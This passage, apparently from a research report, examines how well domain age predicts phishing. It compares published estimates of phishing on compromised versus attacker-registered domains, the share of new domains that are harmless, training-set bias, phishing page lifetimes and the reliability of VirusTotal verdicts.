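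Blocking all the flagged sites would be unreasonable, since more than 96% of them would stay harmless all year and the forecast doesn't predict when an attack would happen. The forecast is more useful to a hosting company, which could check the flagged sites' pages every day and ask their owners to update their software. The company would be checking about 17% of its sites, including two-thirds of those that attackers were going to take over. If the bakery's site had been flagged, a daily check of its login page could have found the fake bank form by 11 March, a day before the blocklist did.

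## How much phishing sits on long-established domains?

An age-based classifier tends to miss phishing on domains that have existed for years. Such a domain may belong to a hacked business like the bakery, to a shared host where an attacker has opened a site, or to an attacker who bought an old name. Estimates since 2020 of the share of phishing on hacked sites range from 24% to 38%, while a 2026 estimate of the hacked share of all malicious domains is 11%. The figures differ largely because researchers counted different things, and because several of them used a domain's age to decide whether someone had hacked it.

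### Published estimates

Hacked sites once accounted for most phishing. CircleID (2009) reported that, by APWG's count, phishers had registered only 5,591 of 30,454 phishing domains, or about 18%. Most of the others belonged to owners who did not know attackers had put phishing pages on their servers.

Three measurements from overlapping periods in 2020 and 2021 give very different shares of phishing on compromised sites. PhishLabs, a security company, examined 100,000 phishing sites and classed 38.3% as compromised, 37.4% as free hosting and 24.3% as maliciously registered. Excluding free hosting raises the compromised share to 61% (38.3 / (38.3 + 24.3)). SIDN Labs' *Applying the COMAR classifier to 35k unique phishing URLs* reports that COMAR classified 23.8% of the domains in addresses from APWG and PhishTank as compromised. *Phishing Landscape 2021*, by the consulting firm Interisle,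 puts the share at 35%.

More recent estimates are no closer together. Interisle now publishes its counts on the Cybercrime Information Center website, where *Phishing Activity* classes 74% of the phishing domains from the year to April 2026 as maliciously registered. In December 2026 Mohamed Hamed, founder of the security company PhishEye, published a count of phishing "indicators" (addresses, domains and server numbers). According to CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not*, 31.3% of them were on hosting platforms. The table compares these figures with two studies from earlier sections.

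| Source | Period | What was counted | Registered by attackers | Compromised | Shared hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interisle | May 2020–Apr 2021 | 497,949 domains | 65% | 35% | No separate figure |
| PhishLabs | Dec 2020–Feb 2021 | 100,000 sites | 24.3% | 38.3% | 37.4% |
| SIDN Labs | Jan–Jun 2021 | 35,519 domains | 76.2% | 23.8% | Excluded |
| Lim and colleagues | Jul 2021–Oct 2024 | 690,502 domains | 66.1% | 33.9% | Mostly excluded |
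| Cybercrime Information Center | May 2025–Apr 2026 | 3,103,438 domains | 74.0% | 26.0% | 10.2% of attacks, a separate count |
| *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* | Jan–May 2026 | 1,520,050 malicious domains of all kinds | 89.3% | 10.7% | No separate figure |
| CircleID | Jul–Oct 2026 | 29,300 indicators | 67.3% together with compromised | See left | 31.3% |

### Counting sites, domains or attacks

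Hosting platforms account for a much smaller share of phishing when researchers count domains instead of sites. Interisle's *Research Methodology* explains that the firm counts a host such as web.app once, however many phishing sites its customers create. If 1,000 phishing sites divide as PhishLabs found, 374 of them use free hosting. If those 374 share ten platforms and each of the other 626 sites has its own domain, the total is 636 domains, and free hosting falls from 37% of the sites to under 2% of the domains. Counting domains suits registrars, which sell them, but the share of addresses matters more to a classifier's developer because the classifier has to judge every address.

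Counting different units probably also explains part of the gap between the two recent figures for hosting, 10.2% and 31.3%. According to Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Terminology*, Interisle merges reports into a single attack if they share a host name and a target and arrive within seven days of each other. Hamed counted indicators, and included public storage and document services as well as free website builders. The two also used different feeds. Hamed added sites that PhishEye found in public logs of security certificates, while Interisle added a list of domains from the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus.

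Both counts suggest that shared hosting is a lasting part of the problem. Interisle counted 432,990 attacks hosted on such services, up from 202,585 a year earlier, but its total also more than doubled, so the share stayed at about 10%. Strutt and Piscitello (2026), in *Phishing Landscape 2026*, point out that many companies trust any address under a base domain such as pages.dev. A classifier that used the age of pages.dev would make the same mistake. A short list of shared hosts would prevent most such mistakes, because Google, Cloudflare, Vercel and GitHub hosted 83% of the platform phishing in Hamed's data.

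The compromised share also depends on the length of the counting period. Interisle's four quarterly counts from May 2025 to April 2026 add up to 3,723,630 domains, 31.8% of them compromised. In the annual count, which includes each domain only once, 26.0% are compromised. If Interisle classified each domain the same way throughout, compromised domains must have reappeared in later quarters more often than attackers' own domains. That would make sense for hacked sites whose owners never fixed the flaw, and for shared hosts.

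The proportions can also change quickly. Cybercrime Information Center found that the share of maliciously registered domains rose from 64% in the quarter ending in January 2026 to 80% in the quarter ending in April, and was 81% in the quarter after that. The first rise came mainly from a fall in the number of compromised domains, from 308,067 to 144,735, while the number of maliciously registered domains grew by only 5%. A large campaign on hacked sites may have ended, or one of the feeds may have changed what it reported. SIDN Labs likewise warns that some blocklists are better at finding suspicious names than hacked sites, and that a registrar's temporary discount can attract a wave of attackers.

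### When age defines compromise

Many researchers use a domain's age to infer who controls it. Interisle treats a domain as maliciously registered if it appears on a blocklist within 90 days of registration. It also looks for brand names, words such as "login", and groups of domains registered together. Strutt and Piscitello state that every phishing domain that does not qualify as maliciously registered counts as compromised.

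As with Erfan's rules, it would be circular to cite the results as evidence that hacked domains are old. The 90-day limit also has the same weaknesses as the three-month rule that the COMAR team tested. It can mistake new businesses that have been hacked for attackers, and patient attackers for hacked businesses. PhishLabs rejects age rules because vulnerable systems on the internet are often attacked within minutes. Interisle acknowledges that its test misses domains that attackers hold for more than 90 days, and mentions that other researchers have used a 150-day limit.

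PhishLabs staff instead checked phishing sites while they were still online, looking for legitimate content elsewhere on the domain or signs that it had once had a legitimate use. They could recognise a newly hacked business this way, but they could also mistake an attacker's purchase of an expired domain for a hack. The company's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reported that 24.3% of phishing sites were on maliciously registered domains between December 2020 and February 2021. For the first quarter of 2021, it reported 23.1% on free domain registrations, nearly twice as many as on paid ones, which implies about 35% in total. The two periods share two months, so a change in attackers' behaviour is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

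A stricter definition can change the answer even more. Nosyk and colleagues wanted a sample with no hacked sites, so they kept only domains that were at most 90 days old when blocklisted and that a registrar or registry disabled within the following month. Of about 108,000 domains reported between August 2023 and January 2024, about 28,000 qualified, or 26%. They also cite a count for the year to April 2023 in which attackers had registered 725,000 of 1.1 million blocklisted domains, or about 66%. Because their test deliberately excludes doubtful cases, the 26% isn't an estimate of the share that attackers registered, and it would be misleading to label all the remaining 74% as compromised.

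### The leftover group in Lim and colleagues' data

Lim and colleagues did not use a cutoff for age. They first removed the million most popular domains, which took out many shared hosts. They then classified a domain as maliciously registered if it met any of four conditions:

- The domain or subdomain contained one of the 1,000 most imitated brand names.
- It resembled a misspelling of one of the 200 most imitated brands.
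- It looked random because it contained no English words.
- Someone had registered it at the same time and through the same registrar as others with similar names.

These tests flagged 455,525 domains. The researchers labeled all the others compromised, although an attacker could easily register a name like green-garden-shop.example that none of the tests would flag.

The ages suggest that this happened often. Half of the supposedly compromised domains with known dates were on a blocklist within 86 days of registration, compared with 12% within three months among the COMAR team's known hacked domains. If a fraction g of the leftover group was really hacked, 12% of those domains were under three months old, and all the others were that young, the share under three months would be 0.12g + (1 − g). That share reaches one half only if g is at most 0.57. Genuine hacked sites would then make up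 at most about 19% of all the phishing domains, instead of 34%. If some of the attackers' own domains in the group were older, g would be lower still.

The domain endings also suggest that Lim and colleagues counted many attacker-registered domains as compromised. They classed 30,672 of 84,686 phishing domains under .top as compromised, or 36%. SIDN Labs found only about 4% compromised among phishing domains in the newer generic endings, which include .top. Another 4,600 of the domains that Lim and colleagues classed as compromised were .tk names used to imitate the Russian online shop Ozon. Since .tk names were free until early 2023, it is much more plausible that attackers registered most of these than that they broke into thousands of small .tk websites.

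The team checked 1,000 domains by hand, all from the maliciously registered group. About 72% had no copies in the Internet Archive, which fits the label. Because the sample came from only one group, the check doesn't show how many attackers' domains ended up in the other group.

The count may also miss some hacked sites. The test for random-looking names could catch a German or Polish business whose domain contains no English word, and 28% of all domains met that condition. The 19% is therefore an upper limit only for hacked domains within the leftover group, and the total share of hacked domains could be higher.

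### The three-year rule in the 2026 study

*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* uses a simpler rule, counting a malicious domain as compromised if it was at least three years old when VirusTotal first recorded it or if it ranked among the 500,000 most popular domains. Only 2,838 of the 162,129 compromised domains qualified by popularity alone, so nearly all met the age threshold.

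In the study, attacker-created domains had a median age of 60 days, and 90% were at most 403 days old. These figures don't show that attackers avoid older domains, because the rule had already put every domain aged 1,095 days (three years) or more in the other group. In the extreme case where attackers had bought all of those older domains, about 12% of attacker-created domains with known dates would be at least three years old, and the 90th percentile would be above three years instead of just over one.

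The selection of domains may also have excluded many hacked sites. If a domain's first-seen date on VirusTotal is when someone first submitted it for scanning, the sample would omit a business site first scanned in 2019 and hacked in 2026. Old domains have had more time to be scanned. This exclusion and the inclusion of malware and fraud as well as phishing could explain much of the difference between 10.7% and the other estimates.

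### How many attacks an age rule would miss

A developer needs only the domains' ages, not who controls each one, to work out how much phishing an age rule misses. Some of the same studies provide those ages.

In the SIDN Labs data, between 26% and 36% of phishing domains in early 2021 were at least a year old, assuming that those without registration dates were similar to the rest. Of all the phishing domains, 76.2% were maliciously registered, and 16% of these were at least a year old when they reached a blocklist, which is about 12% of the total. The rest were compromised domains, and about 57% of these were at least six years old, which adds another 14%. The published figures don't include the share of compromised domains between one and six years old, so the upper figure of 36% assumes that every compromised domain was at least a year old.

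Combining the two groups in the 2026 study gives a somewhat lower figure of 21%. Of the 1,158,280 attacker-created domains with usable dates, 10%, or about 116,000, were more than 403 days old. Adding the 159,291 domains that were at least three years old brings the total to about 275,000 out of 1.32 million.

These percentages leave out most shared hosting. Let h be the share of phishing addresses on shared hosts and o the share of the remaining addresses that are on domains over a year old. If the hosts' own domains are all over a year old, a rule that trusts any domain older than that misses a fraction

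M = h + (1 − h)o.

The rule misses 29% of phishing if h is 10% and o is 21%, and 56% if h is 31% and o is 36%. This range is rough because it combines data from different years and treats shares of domains as shares of addresses. A classifier that recognises shared hosts and judges their customers separately would reduce the fraction missed among the remaining phishing to o, or about 21% to 36%.

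The age of phishing domains also varies widely by target. In Lim and colleagues' data, the median age at blocklisting was 42 days for all phishing domains, 1.4 days for those imitating the United States Postal Service, and 440 days for those imitating Microsoft. A one-year rule would miss more than half of the Microsoft imitations with known dates, even before counting any on shared hosting. A company that mainly wants to protect its employees' Microsoft accounts would get much less from the rule than the overall figures suggest.

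### Old domains that attackers buy

Some of these older domains belong to attackers who bought them second-hand. Whether a classifier treats such a domain as old depends on how it changed hands. *WHOIS Lost in Translation* (Lauinger, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual process after an owner fails to renew. The registrar can keep the domain for up to 45 days, the owner then has 30 days to recover it, and the registry deletes it five days later. If the bakery's domain had expired on 1 March and the registrar had kept it for the full 45 days, anyone could have registered it on 20 May. Some registrars delete domains sooner.

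A domain gets a new creation date if someone registers it after deletion, but it may keep the old one if it is sold privately or auctioned before deletion. The table shows what a classifier would find if an attacker obtained the bakery's domain in each of these ways, or bought an unused name and waited.

| How the attacker gets the domain | Creation date | Apparent age |
|---|---|---|
| Buys it from the bakery | 2014 | More than 11 years |
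| Wins it at auction before deletion | Usually 2014 | More than 11 years |
| Registers it after deletion | Date of the new registration | A few days, though older records remain |
| Registers an unused name and waits a year | Date of that registration | One year |

In the first half of 2026, Infoblox, a network security company, counted about 65,000 re-registrations of deleted domains a day, nearly 20% of all new registrations. Lauinger and colleagues found that buyers were about three times as likely to re-register a .com domain that had been registered for at least nine years as one that lapsed after its first year.

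An age rule handles these domains correctly as long as it has the creation date. Some country-code registries do not publish that date, and a developer who uses the first recorded DNS lookup instead could include the previous owner's years in the domain's age. Neither Infoblox nor Lauinger and colleagues counted sales in which the domain keeps its original creation date, which would cause errors even in a classifier with complete registration data.

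There is less evidence about how often phishers buy expired domains. The largest buyer that Infoblox has identified is a group it calls Sable Squirrel, which has more than 10,000 domains. Infoblox's *Sable Squirrel* (2026) estimates the group's domain budget at $7 million, or about $700 per domain. Its main business is illegal sports streaming and gambling. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports that Infoblox confirmed 405 of the domains, about 4%, as control servers for malware. At $700, an old domain would be a poor purchase for a phisher who expects to lose it within days. Less desirable expired domains cost far less, however, and SIDN's *Used domain names are valuable* lists phishing among their uses. Most buyers' purposes are also hard to determine. Infoblox tried to count the re-registered domains that were in active use and those that investors were holding for resale,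 but the records were often too ambiguous.

Registering a domain and waiting to use it is cheaper, and attackers may have done this with some of the 16% of their domains that were at least a year old in the SIDN Labs data. Others may be hacked sites that COMAR misclassified, second-hand names that kept their original registration dates, or phishing domains that took a long time to reach blocklists. Lim and colleagues' maliciously registered group has a similar tail of old domains, with a median age of 16 days at blocklisting but a mean of 206.

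### A measurement that would settle the question

Researchers could mostly answer this question by taking a random sample of phishing addresses and finding out who controlled each domain, using evidence other than the domain's age. Registrars' account records show whether a domain has had the same customer for years, and hosting companies' access logs may show how a phishing page got onto the site. Where those records are unavailable, researchers could contact the owner. For each address, they would record whether it was on a shared host, when the domain's current registration began, and when the domain last changed hands.

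A sample of about 1,800 addresses would be enough to estimate a share of about 25% to within two percentage points with 95% confidence (1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.02²). The COMAR team labeled 1,321 domains by hand, so a sample of this size is feasible, although getting records from hundreds of companies would be harder than visiting home pages.

The source of the addresses would matter more. If new domains with suspicious names are easier to add to blocklists than pages hidden on hacked sites, every estimate based on blocklists understates the share of phishing on old domains. Some of the sample should therefore come from links that people received or opened, which mail and browser companies could supply. Researchers could then weight each address by its number of visitors. They would also need to collect the sample over at least a year, because a study confined to one quarter of Interisle's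 recent data could have put the compromised share at either 36% or 19%, depending on the quarter.

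## How often are new and short-lived domains harmless?

An age-based classifier also flags harmless new sites, like the clinic's. Published estimates of the share of new domains that are bad range from about 1% to more than 70%, because researchers define "new" and "bad" differently. The estimates that count only malicious domains go no higher than about 20%, so most new domains are probably not malicious. Many new domains have no working website, which reduces the number of honest sites that an age rule affects.

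### What the estimates count

The highest figure comes from Unit 42, which reported in 2019 that over 70% of newly registered domains were malicious, suspicious or "not safe for work", though only 1.27% were malicious. The suspicious class included parked domains, which have an owner but no real website, and pages with too little content to judge. The "not safe for work" class included gambling and nudity. The three classes are so broad that they also covered 7.6% of the 10,000 most popular sites.

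Unit 42's benign class covered only business, computing and shopping sites. Everything else, probably including the clinic's health site, went into a class called "other". The benign and "other" classes together made up less than 30% of new domains.

The 70% partly reflects how new the domains are. An owner may need weeks to build a website after registering its domain, and a scanner that visits before then will find an empty page. The clinic's domain could have counted as suspicious on 5 March and harmless a week later.

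In *Not What It Used To Be* (2026), Szurdi, Ramesh and colleagues at Unit 42's parent company have since sorted 343 million registered domains of all ages into malicious, benign and "low-content" groups, counting gambling and adult sites as benign. In September 2025, 3.8% of domains under older generic endings such as .com were malicious and 22.4% had little or no content. Under endings introduced since 2021, the shares were 23.8% and 49.6%. Empty pages are therefore common even among established domains, and the share that is malicious depends heavily on the ending.

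The network company Akamai flagged 20.1% of newly observed domains as malicious (Tilborghs and Ferreira, 2022, *Flagging 13 Million Malicious Domains in 1 Month with Newly Observed Domains*). It counted a domain as newly observed if nobody in its data had looked it up in the previous 60 days. Akamai flagged almost 79 million domains in six months, which implies a total of about 390 million newly observed domains. Unit 42 found 200,000 new registrations a day, which would add up to only about 36 million in six months. Most of Akamai's newly observed domains therefore cannot have been new registrations, and some were probably old sites with few visitors.

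Akamai's verdicts are also hard to check. Most came from more than 190 in-house rules based on evidence such as the domain name and the server's network. Tilborghs and Ferreira found that 91.4% of the flagged names were missing from a large outside database, and almost all the rest had no verdict there. Akamai later found only 329 errors, but it relies on customers to report them.

Infoblox's figures are similar to Akamai's. Infoblox (2025) classed 25.1% of 100.8 million newly observed domains as malicious or suspicious. Infoblox's *The Cybercrime Machine* (2026) rated nearly 25% of 120 million as high or critical risk. Neither figure is a count of confirmed attacks, and because the wording changed, it is unclear whether they measure the same thing.

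Foremski and Vixie (2018), in *The modality of mortality in domain names*, followed 23.8 million domains for a week after their sensors first saw someone look them up, which could be months after registration. The study, which is the basis for Vixie's proposal for a cooling-off period, counted a domain as dead if a blocklist added it, or if the registry's servers or the domain's own DNS host stopped listing it. The first of these events was blocklisting for 6.7% of the domains, removal from the registry's servers for 2.5%, and removal by the DNS host for 0.2%. Many of the 9.3% that died had therefore been reported but had not disappeared.

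Later papers have sometimes made new domains look worse than these results show. Foremski and Vixie's four-hour median applies only to the 9.3% of domains that died, but *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) cites them as finding that most newly observed domains become inactive after four hours. It also describes Akamai's 20.1% as a share of newly registered domains.

Data from Nosyk and colleagues give a lower estimate for new registrations. To build a sample of harmless domains, they gathered domains registered in the same period as their phishing domains, removed about 1 million that appeared on two blocklists, and kept 19 million. The blocklisted share was therefore at most about 5%, not counting malicious domains that neither blocklist had found.

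| Source | Domains counted | What counted as bad | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, 2019 | Newly registered | Malicious, suspicious or not safe for work | Over 70% |
| Unit 42, 2019 | Newly registered | Malicious only | 1.27% |
| Nosyk and colleagues, 2023–24 | Newly registered | On either of two blocklists | At most about 5% |
| Foremski and Vixie, 2017–18 | Never seen before | Blocklisted or removed within a week | 9.3% |
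| Tilborghs and Ferreira, 2022 | Not seen for 60 days | Malicious, mostly by in-house rules | 20.1% |
| Infoblox, 2025 | Newly observed | Malicious or suspicious | 25.1% |
| Infoblox, 2026 | Newly observed | High or critical risk | Nearly 25% |

The number of harmless domains that an age rule flags changes little with the estimate of how many new domains are malicious. At 200,000 registrations a day, about 6.4 million domains are less than 32 days old at any time. A rule that flags all of them would be wrong about roughly 6.1 million if 5% are malicious, and 4.8 million if 25% are.

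The number of working websites among them matters more. If less than 30% of new domains are benign or "other", as in Unit 42's data, the rule flags fewer than about 1.9 million working sites at a time. This figure excludes domains whose owners are still building a site or use the domain only for email. Szurdi and colleagues acknowledge that classifying domains by their web content can miss such uses.

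### Age, registered term and lifetime

A domain's lifetime is the time from its registration to its deletion, so nobody knows it yet when a visitor opens a page. On 12 March, the records show that the clinic's domain is seven days old and, if the clinic paid for one year, that its registration runs until 5 March 2027, but not whether the clinic will renew it. Evidence that malicious domains are short-lived therefore doesn't establish that a newly registered domain is likely to be malicious.

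A domain's age is still useful to a defender, especially on the first day. In Foremski and Vixie's study, 9.3% of the domains died within a week of the first sighting, and about 63% of those deaths occurred within 24 hours. This means that 0.093 × 0.63 = 5.9% of all the domains died on the first day and another 3.4% died later in the week. A domain that survived its first day therefore had a 3.4 / 94.1 = 3.6% chance of dying during the rest of the week, compared with 9.3% at the start. However, a malicious domain would also look like a survivor if the attacker waited before using it.

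The registration term is a weaker clue because honest owners often register for a single year. *Domain Name Lifetimes* (Affinito, Sommese and colleagues, 2022) measured lifetimes under ten large top-level domains between 2011 and 2021. Its abstract says that 95% of lifetimes were exactly one year under most of the ten, with .com as the exception. But the detailed results support a figure that high only for some newer endings, such as .xyz, where about 93% of lifetimes were about one year. Under .com, 60% of lifetimes were at most a year, and .net, .org, .info and .biz showed similar trends. The share for .us was 78%.

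Even these figures exaggerate how quickly owners give up domains, because Affinito and colleagues counted only lifetimes that had ended. The bakery's domain is still active, so it would not be in the data. Suppose owners register 100 domains at the start of a five-year study, drop 60 after one year and keep 40 for a decade. The data would include the 60 one-year lifetimes but none of the 40 longer ones.

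Affinito and colleagues also compared domains from 2018 onwards with a blocklist run by Spamhaus. Of the 11.3 million domain lifetimes that lasted 364 days or less, 1.3 million, or about 12%, involved domains known to be malicious. The paper reports this share as 24.27%, but that figure appears to be the share of malicious lifetimes that were short, because 1.3 million is about 24% of the roughly 5.5 million malicious lifetimes of any length in the data.

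| Lifetime | Number | On the blocklist | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 364 days or less | 11.3 million | 1.3 million | 12% |
| A year or more | 46.8 million | 4.1 million | 9% |

By these counts, a short life would be only a weak sign of abuse, even if a classifier could know it in advance. But the blocklist may have missed many malicious domains. A country-code registry told Affinito and colleagues that the short-lived domains missing from blocklists were still due to abuse. If that holds for other registries, the true share in the first row is far above 12%.

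A domain deleted before its registration expires may not be short-lived. For example, an owner might register a domain for five years and delete it after two. Over three weeks, Barron, Miramirkhani and Nikiforakis found 173,292 domains that had been deleted early (*Now You See It, Now You Don't*, 2019). Of these, 81% had been registered for more than a year, and the median time from registration to deletion was 458 days.

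Barron and colleagues consider early deletion suspicious because the owner normally gets no refund. Only 0.23% of the deleted domains were on the blocklists they checked, or 2.9% counting domains that probably shared an owner with a blocklisted one. But the same blocklists contained only 0.47% of suspended domains, most of which Barron and colleagues expected to be malicious. A low blocklist rate is therefore weak evidence that the deleted domains were harmless.

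A disappearance can also be temporary. About 5% of the domains that vanished from registry files were suspended at first but active again a week later. Registrars can suspend a domain if its owner does not answer questions about contact details, so some of these owners may have only missed an email. A developer who treated every suspension as proof of abuse would mislabel those owners' sites.

### Harmless domains with short lives

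Sommese and colleagues provide the best evidence on very short-lived domains. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they used public logs of security certificates to find 6.8 million new domains that were not yet in registries' daily files. About 1% never appeared in those files. The team confirmed that 42,358 domains had been registered and removed between one daily file and the next, and more than half of these lasted less than six hours.

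Two large registrars told the team that such domains were most likely malicious. The registrars usually removed these domains because of abuse, account suspensions or credit card fraud. They also named two legitimate reasons for removal, which they called exceptionally rare: "domain tasting", in which a buyer tries out a name and returns it within the five-day refund period, and a customer's right to cancel a purchase.

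The registrars gave no numbers, and only 5% of the confirmed domains ever appeared on any blocklist the team checked. The main evidence that almost all of them were malicious is therefore the registrars' own statements. Some may have been fraudulent purchases that never hosted a phishing page. Training a phishing classifier on those would help little, because nobody would have visited them.

Some short-lived domains may also be legitimate temporary projects on cloud platforms. Foremski and Vixie found that DNS hosts had removed 0.8% of new names under .net within a week, nearly all of them on Microsoft's Azure platform. Customers probably created many of these for tests and then deleted them, but Foremski and Vixie did not examine what the names were used for.

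Domains for elections, weddings and product launches can be useful for a few months and then lapse after a year, but none of these studies counted them. The closest evidence is an ICANN study, cited by Affinito and colleagues, of new domains related to COVID-19. It flagged about 1.8% as malicious, even though the pandemic was an obvious subject for scams. Some of the remaining domains may have been speculative purchases with no website.

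Domains that last less than a day are probably mostly abusive, so an age rule does little harm by blocking them. Domains that last a year are common, and most have no record of abuse. When the clinic's domain is a week old, a classifier cannot tell how long the domain will last.

### Why training data hide harmless new sites

Popularity rankings contain few new sites, so taking harmless examples from them changes what a classifier learns. Suppose half of a training set is phishing and, as earlier, 64% of the phishing domains are under a year old. If a fraction h of the harmless domains are also under a year old, the share of young examples that are phishing is 0.64 / (0.64 + h). The values of h below are illustrative.

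| Source of harmless examples | Harmless domains under a year old (h) | Young examples that are phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity ranking | 1% | 98% |
| Addresses that people visit | 10% | 86% |
| Domains registered in the past year | 100% | 39% |

A classifier trained on harmless examples from a popularity ranking learns to treat a domain's newness as almost proof of phishing. If all the harmless examples are new, it learns to treat newness as a slight sign that a domain is harmless, which would also be misleading in ordinary browsing. To get realistic estimates, a developer needs new and old harmless domains in the proportions that visitors encounter them.

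The developer won't notice the mistake if the test set comes from the same ranking. A rule that flags every domain under a year old would have a false-positive rate of 1% on the ranking, 10% on visited addresses and 100% on new harmless domains, but the developer would see only the 1%. Reporting the rate separately for domains under 30 days old would reveal the problem, if the test set contained enough of them.

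### Telling new domains apart without using age

INFERMAL avoids this problem by comparing new domains with other new domains, so age could not separate the two groups. Nosyk and colleagues compared 14,474 domains that attackers had registered for phishing with about 15,400 domains registered in the same period. They sampled the second group from the 19 million in proportion to registrars' market shares.

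The team used logistic regression to estimate how the terms of sale affected the odds that a domain was malicious. Each dollar of discount raised the odds by about 1.3%, and registration restrictions, such as limits on who may buy a name, lowered them by about 19%. The ordinary price and the available payment methods did not clearly distinguish malicious registrations from benign ones.

These effects are too small to replace age in a classifier. If 5% of new domains are malicious, a $10 discount raises the probability that a new domain is malicious to about 5.7%, and restrictions lower it to about 4.1%. A clinic should not get a phishing warning because it bought its domain in a sale.

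A second model, which gives much larger numbers, instead estimates how many malicious domains attackers register with each combination of registrar and top-level domain. One dollar of discount was associated with 49% more malicious domains, and tools for automated registration with 401% more. These results can help a registrar find out what attracts attackers, but they do not give the probability that a customer is an attacker, because the same offers may also attract many honest customers.

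The terms of sale alone explained about 11% of the variation in whether a domain was malicious, and adding differences between individual registrars and top-level domains raised this to 47%. A classifier could use those differences, but it would rate a legitimate clinic as riskier because of its registrar's other customers. Evidence about the registration itself, such as the signs of bulk buying that PREDATOR uses, is fairer to small businesses.

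The records list the discounts and payment methods each registrar offered, but not which ones a buyer used. The malicious group also leaves out domains that attackers held for more than 90 days, so the results may not apply to attackers who wait longer.

### Following a random sample of registrations

Researchers could estimate how often new domains are harmless by drawing a random sample from registries' records and following each domain for at least a year. They would visit each site repeatedly, record whether it was malicious, working or empty, and ask the owner what the domain was registered for. They would count empty domains separately until someone used them. If about 5% of new domains are malicious, a sample of about 1,800 would be enough to estimate that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01²).

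That sample would contain only about 18 domains that vanished within a day, so researchers would need a separate sample of those. Public data would not be enough, because in a test on .nl, Sommese and colleagues' method found only 99 of the 334 domains that the registry knew had appeared and disappeared between two daily files. Registrars would also need to disclose why they removed each domain, distinguishing phishing from payment fraud and cancelled purchases.

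Researchers could not work out a classifier's false-positive rate from even a perfect count of registrations, because some new domains get thousands of visitors and others get none. Browser and mail companies could supply a random sample of visits to domains under a year old, without identifying the visitors, and researchers could check those pages in the same way. The sample would replace the assumption that 10% of harmless visits go to young domains. If the figure were 2%, the one-year age rule would raise about 2,000 false alarms in 100,000 visits instead of 9,990.

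## When a phishing label is correct, and for how long

The bakery's login page reached a blocklist two days after the break-in and stayed on it for eight weeks after the repair. Researchers have timed most of these stages in real attacks, but usually one at a time and with different sets of addresses. Many phishing pages go offline within hours or days of being reported, but their labels can stay on file for months.

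### From the first victim to the last

In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) timed phishing attacks that imitated one large financial company. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the site they copy, or send victims there afterwards, so the company's logs contained traces of visits to 404,628 phishing addresses between October 2018 and September 2019. On average, the first victim arrived about an hour after what was probably the attacker's own test visit. The address appeared on a phishing list 8 hours and 44 minutes after the first victim arrived. The last victim came 12 hours and 26 minutes after the listing, about 21 hours after the first.

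About 63% of the victims had visited before the phishing page was listed. After the listing, browser warnings more than halved the attacks' success rate within two hours but took seven hours to reach their full effect. A developer who treats every unlisted address as harmless would therefore mislabel a typical phishing page while it does most of its damage.

Some campaigns last far longer than the 21-hour average. The largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89% of victims, and the campaign with the most recorded visits from known customers ran for 259 days on one hacked domain. Oest and colleagues generally examined only the week before and the week after each listing, which limits how much long campaigns raise the average.

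A phishing page can stay online after its last victim has visited it. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) took 286,237 addresses from APWG's list and used software to revisit each one every 30 minutes until three visits in a row failed. Half of the pages were gone within 5.46 hours of listing, but the mean lifetime was 54 hours because a minority lasted for weeks. The median was 1.8 hours for pages imitating the United States Postal Service and 12.6 hours for those imitating Instagram.

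These lifetimes are less certain than their decimal places make them seem. The software made 2.74 million visits, an average of 9.6 per address. At one visit every 30 minutes, that would cover less than five hours. Either the software visited less often than planned, or the published lifetimes leave out addresses that were already dead. Lee and colleagues also describe the time before listing as minimal, citing Oest and colleagues, but that study found that most victims arrived during this time.

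The end of an attack is also hard to date. About 3.2% of the addresses started working again after three failed visits, and a false suspension notice can make a live attack look finished.

Lee and colleagues compared their results with Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist built into Chrome, Firefox and Safari. Safe Browsing listed 18.4% of the addresses, but in 84% of those cases the page was already offline. Such an entry is out of date from the start as a warning about what a visitor will see, but it can still correctly record an earlier attack.

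### How VirusTotal's scanners reach a verdict

Many researchers get their labels from VirusTotal, which passes each submitted address to dozens of security companies' scanners and stores the verdicts. The scanners often disagree, so researchers choose a threshold k and label an address malicious if at least k scanners flag it. *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) found that most papers set k at 1 and a few used 2 or 3.

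To test the scanners, the team built 36 phishing pages, half copying PayPal and half copying the US tax agency, the IRS. Each page had a new domain with a random 50-character name, so that nobody would visit it by accident. The team submitted every page to VirusTotal twice a week for four weeks, and replaced them all with blank pages at the start of the third week.

Only 15 of the 68 scanners caught any of the pages before the replacement. The three best caught the same 26 pages. Peng and colleagues suspect that some companies copy one another's blocklists. If these three did, a threshold of 3 would be no stricter than a threshold of 1 for those pages, because all three votes would come from one detection.

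The experiment also showed that VirusTotal collected the results of a scan only when someone requested another scan of the same address. The team submitted two extra phishing pages just once and checked their records for four weeks, but no malicious verdict appeared. In 2019, a researcher who scanned an address once and then looked up the result could therefore have recorded a live phishing page as harmless at any threshold.

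The scanners were also slow to update their verdicts after an attack had ended. The number of malicious verdicts did not fall after the team replaced the phishing pages with blank ones. Avira changed all its verdicts on the PayPal pages to harmless straight after the replacement, then changed them back at the next scan.

### Verdicts that change from day to day

Choo, Nabeel and colleagues (2022), in *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports*, analysed reports on 1.577 billion addresses from July 2019 to January 2022, covering 95 scanners. They measured the scanners' accuracy on smaller, hand-checked sets of phishing, malware and harmless addresses. The best scanners generally reached their highest F1 score about five days after an address first appeared on VirusTotal.

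The team also measured how stable each scanner's verdicts were over a month. A scanner's binary certainty for an address is the share of days on which it called the address malicious, and its detailed certainty is the share of days on which it gave its most common attack type. If a scanner's verdicts on four days are harmless, phishing, malware and malware, its binary certainty is 3/4 and its detailed certainty is 2/4. The scanner's overall scores are the averages over all addresses.

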